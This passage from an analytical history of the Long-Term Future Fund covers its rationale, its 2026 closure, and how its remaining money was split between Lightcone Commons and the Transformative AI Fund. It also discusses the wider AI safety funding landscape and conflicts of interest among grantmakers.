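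The manager also wanted some researchers to be financially independent of AI companies, which paid for a large share of technical safety work. A researcher who hopes to be hired by such a company may hesitate to criticise it. Most other big funders had investments in the companies or friends who ran them. The manager admitted that the LTFF could not come close to balancing the companies' influence, but argued that one independent funder was much better than none.

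Other organisations had already taken over part of a third job, helping people enter the field. BlueDot Impact taught introductory courses, and MATS paired promising researchers with mentors. The LTFF therefore planned fewer grants for beginners and more for people who were changing fields mid-career or already had some training. In a typical MATS cohort, more than two-thirds of the participants applied to the LTFF, and many of their applications were competitive.

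Finally, the LTFF could support odd or unfashionable work that others would not fund. It was less worried about bad publicity than most funders, and it could move into a new subject faster than they could, which took them 6 to 24 months. Parikh, for example, was one of the few people trying to build a field of information security aimed at catastrophic risks.

The manager estimated the cost of all this at well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work. Split between newcomers and established researchers, that would support 5 to 10 people in training and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers, which the manager thought was arguably too few.

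The $1 million figure is an estimate of the least the fund needed to be worth running. It is a tenth of what Bergal had wanted to raise in 2023, and it does not measure how many good projects lacked funding. The manager acknowledged this and referred readers who wanted a full case to the lists of marginal grants and to comparisons with other charities. For $1 million, a donor could have bought 200,000 to 250,000 bednets against malaria. If Manifund's figure for 2025 is right, the LTFF was only just above the minimum a year later.

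One reader agreed with most of the argument but asked why the LTFF should fund people early in their careers when Open Philanthropy did so too. The reader suggested that the LTFF could concentrate on whatever Open Philanthropy was unwilling to support. This would have avoided duplication but left the LTFF with more of the unusual grants that its managers later found hardest to make.

The manager hoped that governments, training programmes and specialised funders would eventually make the LTFF unnecessary, but doubted this would happen soon. In January 2022 there had been serious talk of closing the fund and letting another organisation handle small grants. Almost three years later, many of the proposed replacements still did not exist.

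### A sister fund that ran short within months

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had appealed for money together with the LTFF in 2023, was not short of money in autumn 2024. In *EAIF isn’t currently funding constrained*, posted on 25 November 2024, hbesceli (2024) told donors that more money would not change the fund's immediate decisions. The fund had $3.3 million available and expected to give away about $1.4 million in all of 2024. Its forecast for 2025 was $2.5 million, with an 80% chance of between $1 million and $4 million. According to hbesceli, the LTFF had a greater need for money.

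Even with this much money, the EA Infrastructure Fund was rejecting projects it expected to do some good, and its bar was higher than in earlier years. hbesceli explained that the managers often turned down such projects because they thought the money could do more good outside the fund's own area. A reader found it odd that a group like EA Poland could be short of money while the fund set up to support such groups was not.

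By 5 May 2025 the fund was short of money after all. Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas, and organisations that had relied on it were applying to the EA Infrastructure Fund instead. The managers had also sought out applicants, which took less than a week of full-time work. One organisation received $393,510, and another, a new adviser to very rich donors, received $280,265. Together these grants were almost half of what the fund had expected to give away in 2024.

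The managers had raised the funding bar only slightly, so this shortage was much milder than the LTFF's in 2023, but it developed in little more than five months. A fund that makes a few dozen grants a year can go from having enough money to running short when two or three large applicants appear, so a statement about its finances is useful only if it is dated.

### Why the managers closed the LTFF

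EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that the LTFF would close. Parikh explained the decision in his own name and said other managers might disagree with parts of it. He did not cite a lack of donations as a reason.

He and his colleagues had other work they thought would do more good. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders share applications and costs. Parikh was also unconvinced that the field mainly needed more hours of evaluation to give away the billions of dollars it expected from employees of AI companies. He thought it was more important for people to notice overlooked ideas and act on them quickly.

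Parikh was also tired of institutional friction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which by then housed EA Funds, bore the legal and reputational risk of every grant. Most grants caused no trouble, but many of those that excited him most went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to policy and advocacy. These took up a disproportionate amount of CEA's time, and he found himself considering only grants that CEA could handle easily.

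He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work that way. In 2019 CEA had already declined to pay for the project on burnout that the LTFF's managers had recommended. A refusal at that last step leaves a record, but if a manager decides early that an unusual proposal isn't worth the legal work, it may never be seriously scored, and donors would not find it on a list of near-misses. Losing such proposals was serious because the 2024 appeal had presented the LTFF's tolerance for odd projects as one of its main strengths.

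The remaining reason was that other funders had grown. Manifund compared their AI safety budgets in November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
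| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes |

Manifund's full list has 13 funders, which together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, although that total counts some money twice. Only six of them, accounting for about $142 million (8%), take general applications. The distinction is not exact, since Coefficient Giving, for example, has open calls on particular subjects, and one of its teams accepts other proposals relevant to its goals.

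Even $142 million is more than ten times what the LTFF spent in its busiest year, though much of it goes to bigger projects than those the LTFF funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's average recommendation in its main 2026 round was about $550,000, and Coefficient Giving's new programme for founders starts at $200,000. A person who wants $40,000 has more places to apply than in 2023, but far fewer than one might expect from the $1.85 billion figure.

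BlueDot is one of the clearer replacements. It began as a training organisation, started making grants in 2026, and in September took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given around 40 people budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for quick grants. Together, the two programmes could do much of what the LTFF did for individuals, but neither had its full range, as the manager had predicted in 2024.

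### Dividing the last $3.7 million

Parikh decided against passing the LTFF's name and money to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it, and he wanted their successors to earn their own reputation. The managers set aside about $0.9 million, a quarter of the balance, to start the Transformative AI Fund. They kept control of the remaining $2.8 million or so for existing applicants and other projects meant to improve the long-term future.

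Most of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, which listed the LTFF's contribution as about $2 million. That would leave roughly $800,000 for the fund's usual process. The LTFF also passed almost all its applications to the platform, as long as the applicants had agreed to let other funders see them, so those applicants did not have to apply again.

Lightcone Commons uses a method its developers built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them and say how much each should get before the next one becomes a better use of the money. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. The software then calculates which funders pay for which projects.

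Suppose one funder brings $3 million and another $1 million, and both want the same project to receive $100,000. They split the cost in proportion to their budgets, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If the second funder wants the project to receive $150,000, it pays the extra $50,000 alone.

With about $2 million in a $45 million round, the LTFF would pay about $4,400 of every $100,000 for a project that all the funders wanted, and the full amount for one that no other funder wanted. LTFF donors therefore cannot easily tell which projects the last of their money funded, unless the platform publishes each funder's share.

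The method also handles disagreement differently from the LTFF, which averaged its managers' scores. If three LTFF managers gave an application 5, 1 and 1, it averaged 2.3 and failed at a bar of 2.5. On Lightcone Commons, someone who rates a project highly can put it at the top of a list, and a funder who trusts that person can pay for it. Nobody can block another funder's grant. This helps unusual projects that most evaluators misjudge, but it also makes it easier for a harmful project to get funded because one person likes it.

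The platform normally charges funders 5% on top of their grants, 3% for itself and 2% for the evaluators. Because Habryka ran the platform and was also an LTFF manager, Lightcone agreed to waive both fees for the LTFF, which would save it about $100,000 on $2 million. One reader welcomed the waiver but thought the main conflict of interest was bias in who received the grants, not the fees. The reader expected that in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people who chose them, and considered this inevitable and acceptable so long as everyone recognised it.

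The roles overlapped a good deal. Habryka, Parikh and Lowe Lundin were all evaluators on the platform, and Lowe Lundin leads the Transformative AI Fund, which Parikh advises. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, had offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million. The LTFF's money could have helped to meet that condition, but Tallinn's offer did not depend on it, because the other pledges on Manifund's early list came to about $12.3 million without the LTFF.

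None of this shows that the managers chose badly. Donors gave to the LTFF because they trusted its managers' judgement, and a transfer to strangers would have removed that judgement along with the conflicts of interest. Readers could assess those conflicts more easily if the managers published which recipients they knew personally, as Habryka did for his housemate in 2019.

### The successors' first months

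When Lightcone Commons opened its first round in July 2026, it expected to give away $15–25 million. By November the estimate had risen to about $45 million. The only recipient Manifund could name on 1 November was Manifold Markets, the forecasting site, which had announced a grant of $275,000. By the middle of the month Lightcone Commons had said the round was decided and published a report on it.

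At least one former grantee, Manifold Markets, did well in the new system. It had received $200,000 from the LTFF in early 2022. Its success is poor evidence about the people the LTFF turned down. The platform imported live applications, so someone the fund had rejected in 2023 would have had to apply again or be recommended by an evaluator without applying.

In its first round, Lightcone's smaller fund for research on corrigibility, or keeping AI systems correctable, awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. This gives some idea of how selective funders remained, though the low acceptance rate could be due to weak proposals as easily as a small budget.

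The Transformative AI Fund is closer to the old LTFF. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and anyone can apply at any time. Its team promised a first quarterly report by the end of 2026, with figures and examples of what it funded and why. Its seed money would pay for about 24 grants of the LTFF's usual size, or six of $150,000, so it needed new donors almost immediately.

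The new fund supports work on pandemics and nuclear war only where they involve AI. A proposal to study how Australia could withstand a nuclear war was close to the LTFF's funding bar in its last years, but a similar applicant would now have to look elsewhere. The new fund also puts more weight on new organisations, because it believes the field has plenty of courses and fellowships but too few places for their graduates to work. EA Funds and CEA were meanwhile trying to make it easier to award the legally awkward grants, since these remained within the new fund's remit.

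The change was harder for small donors. Giving What We Can had relied on two funds for reducing catastrophic risks, the LTFF and one run by Longview, and both were closing. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for an evaluation that year. The charity planned to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. It still divided donations that arrived before October 2026 between the two closing funds, so the LTFF's final balance may have been a little larger than the announced $3.7 million.

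### Whether the LTFF had really been short of money

The fund closed with $3.7 million, nearly four times the reserve it held in July 2023, when it was short of money. Its spending had fallen by a much larger factor. The 2023 reserve covered about a month, while $3.7 million would have lasted three years at the rate Manifund reports for 2025.

The later balance therefore does not contradict the earlier shortage. In the summer of 2023 the managers scored and approved applications, then held them back because they could not pay. As late as November 2024, the EA Infrastructure Fund still thought the LTFF needed money more than it did itself. But by August 2026, Parikh was listing as an advantage of his plan that the managers would not have to lower their bar significantly to spend the remaining money. He apparently doubted that the LTFF could quickly spend the whole sum on its own applications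 at the usual standard.

Donations could not have solved every problem the fund had. For example, a hypothetical application for a $40,000 stipend that the managers scored at 2.7 would have failed in August 2023, when the bar was 2.9, and a donor could have rescued it by giving $40,000. If the bar were 2.5 but nobody had time to read the application before the applicant took another job, the fund would keep the money, and another donation would only add to its balance. If the applicant ran a for-profit company and the legal work put the manager off, neither more money nor another evaluator would be sure to help, and the project would need an institution willing to pay for it.

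All three problems probably existed in 2023, when applicants were waiting months for answers and the fund also ran out of money. The evidence for a lack of money is much better for that year because the managers published the funding bar, the reserve and the share of grants on hold, but nothing comparable for 2025. Spending may have fallen because the managers had less time, because better-funded competitors took the best applicants, or because CEA's limits ruled out more of the grants they liked. Parikh's explanation suggests that time and institutional limits were important, but he did not say how many grants either had prevented.

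A rich funder can have the same trouble. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds had money and twelve evaluators in 2026, but its chief executive acknowledged that it had not taken forward some applications the evaluators recommended, according to Manifund.

That wealth might not last, either. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked several people in the field how likely it was that the value or revenue of the leading AI companies would fall by about 80% within two years. One replied that their instinct was "not that low", and that Anthropic's model Claude had given an estimate of 10%. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) wrote that such a fall would affect other donors besides these companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. He suspected that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, were also heavily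 exposed to AI. In 2022 a fall in Meta's share price and the collapse of FTX had both shrunk the field's budget. A crash in AI shares could shrink it again, although one of the people Chen asked thought that money for AI safety would also be worth much less in such a world.
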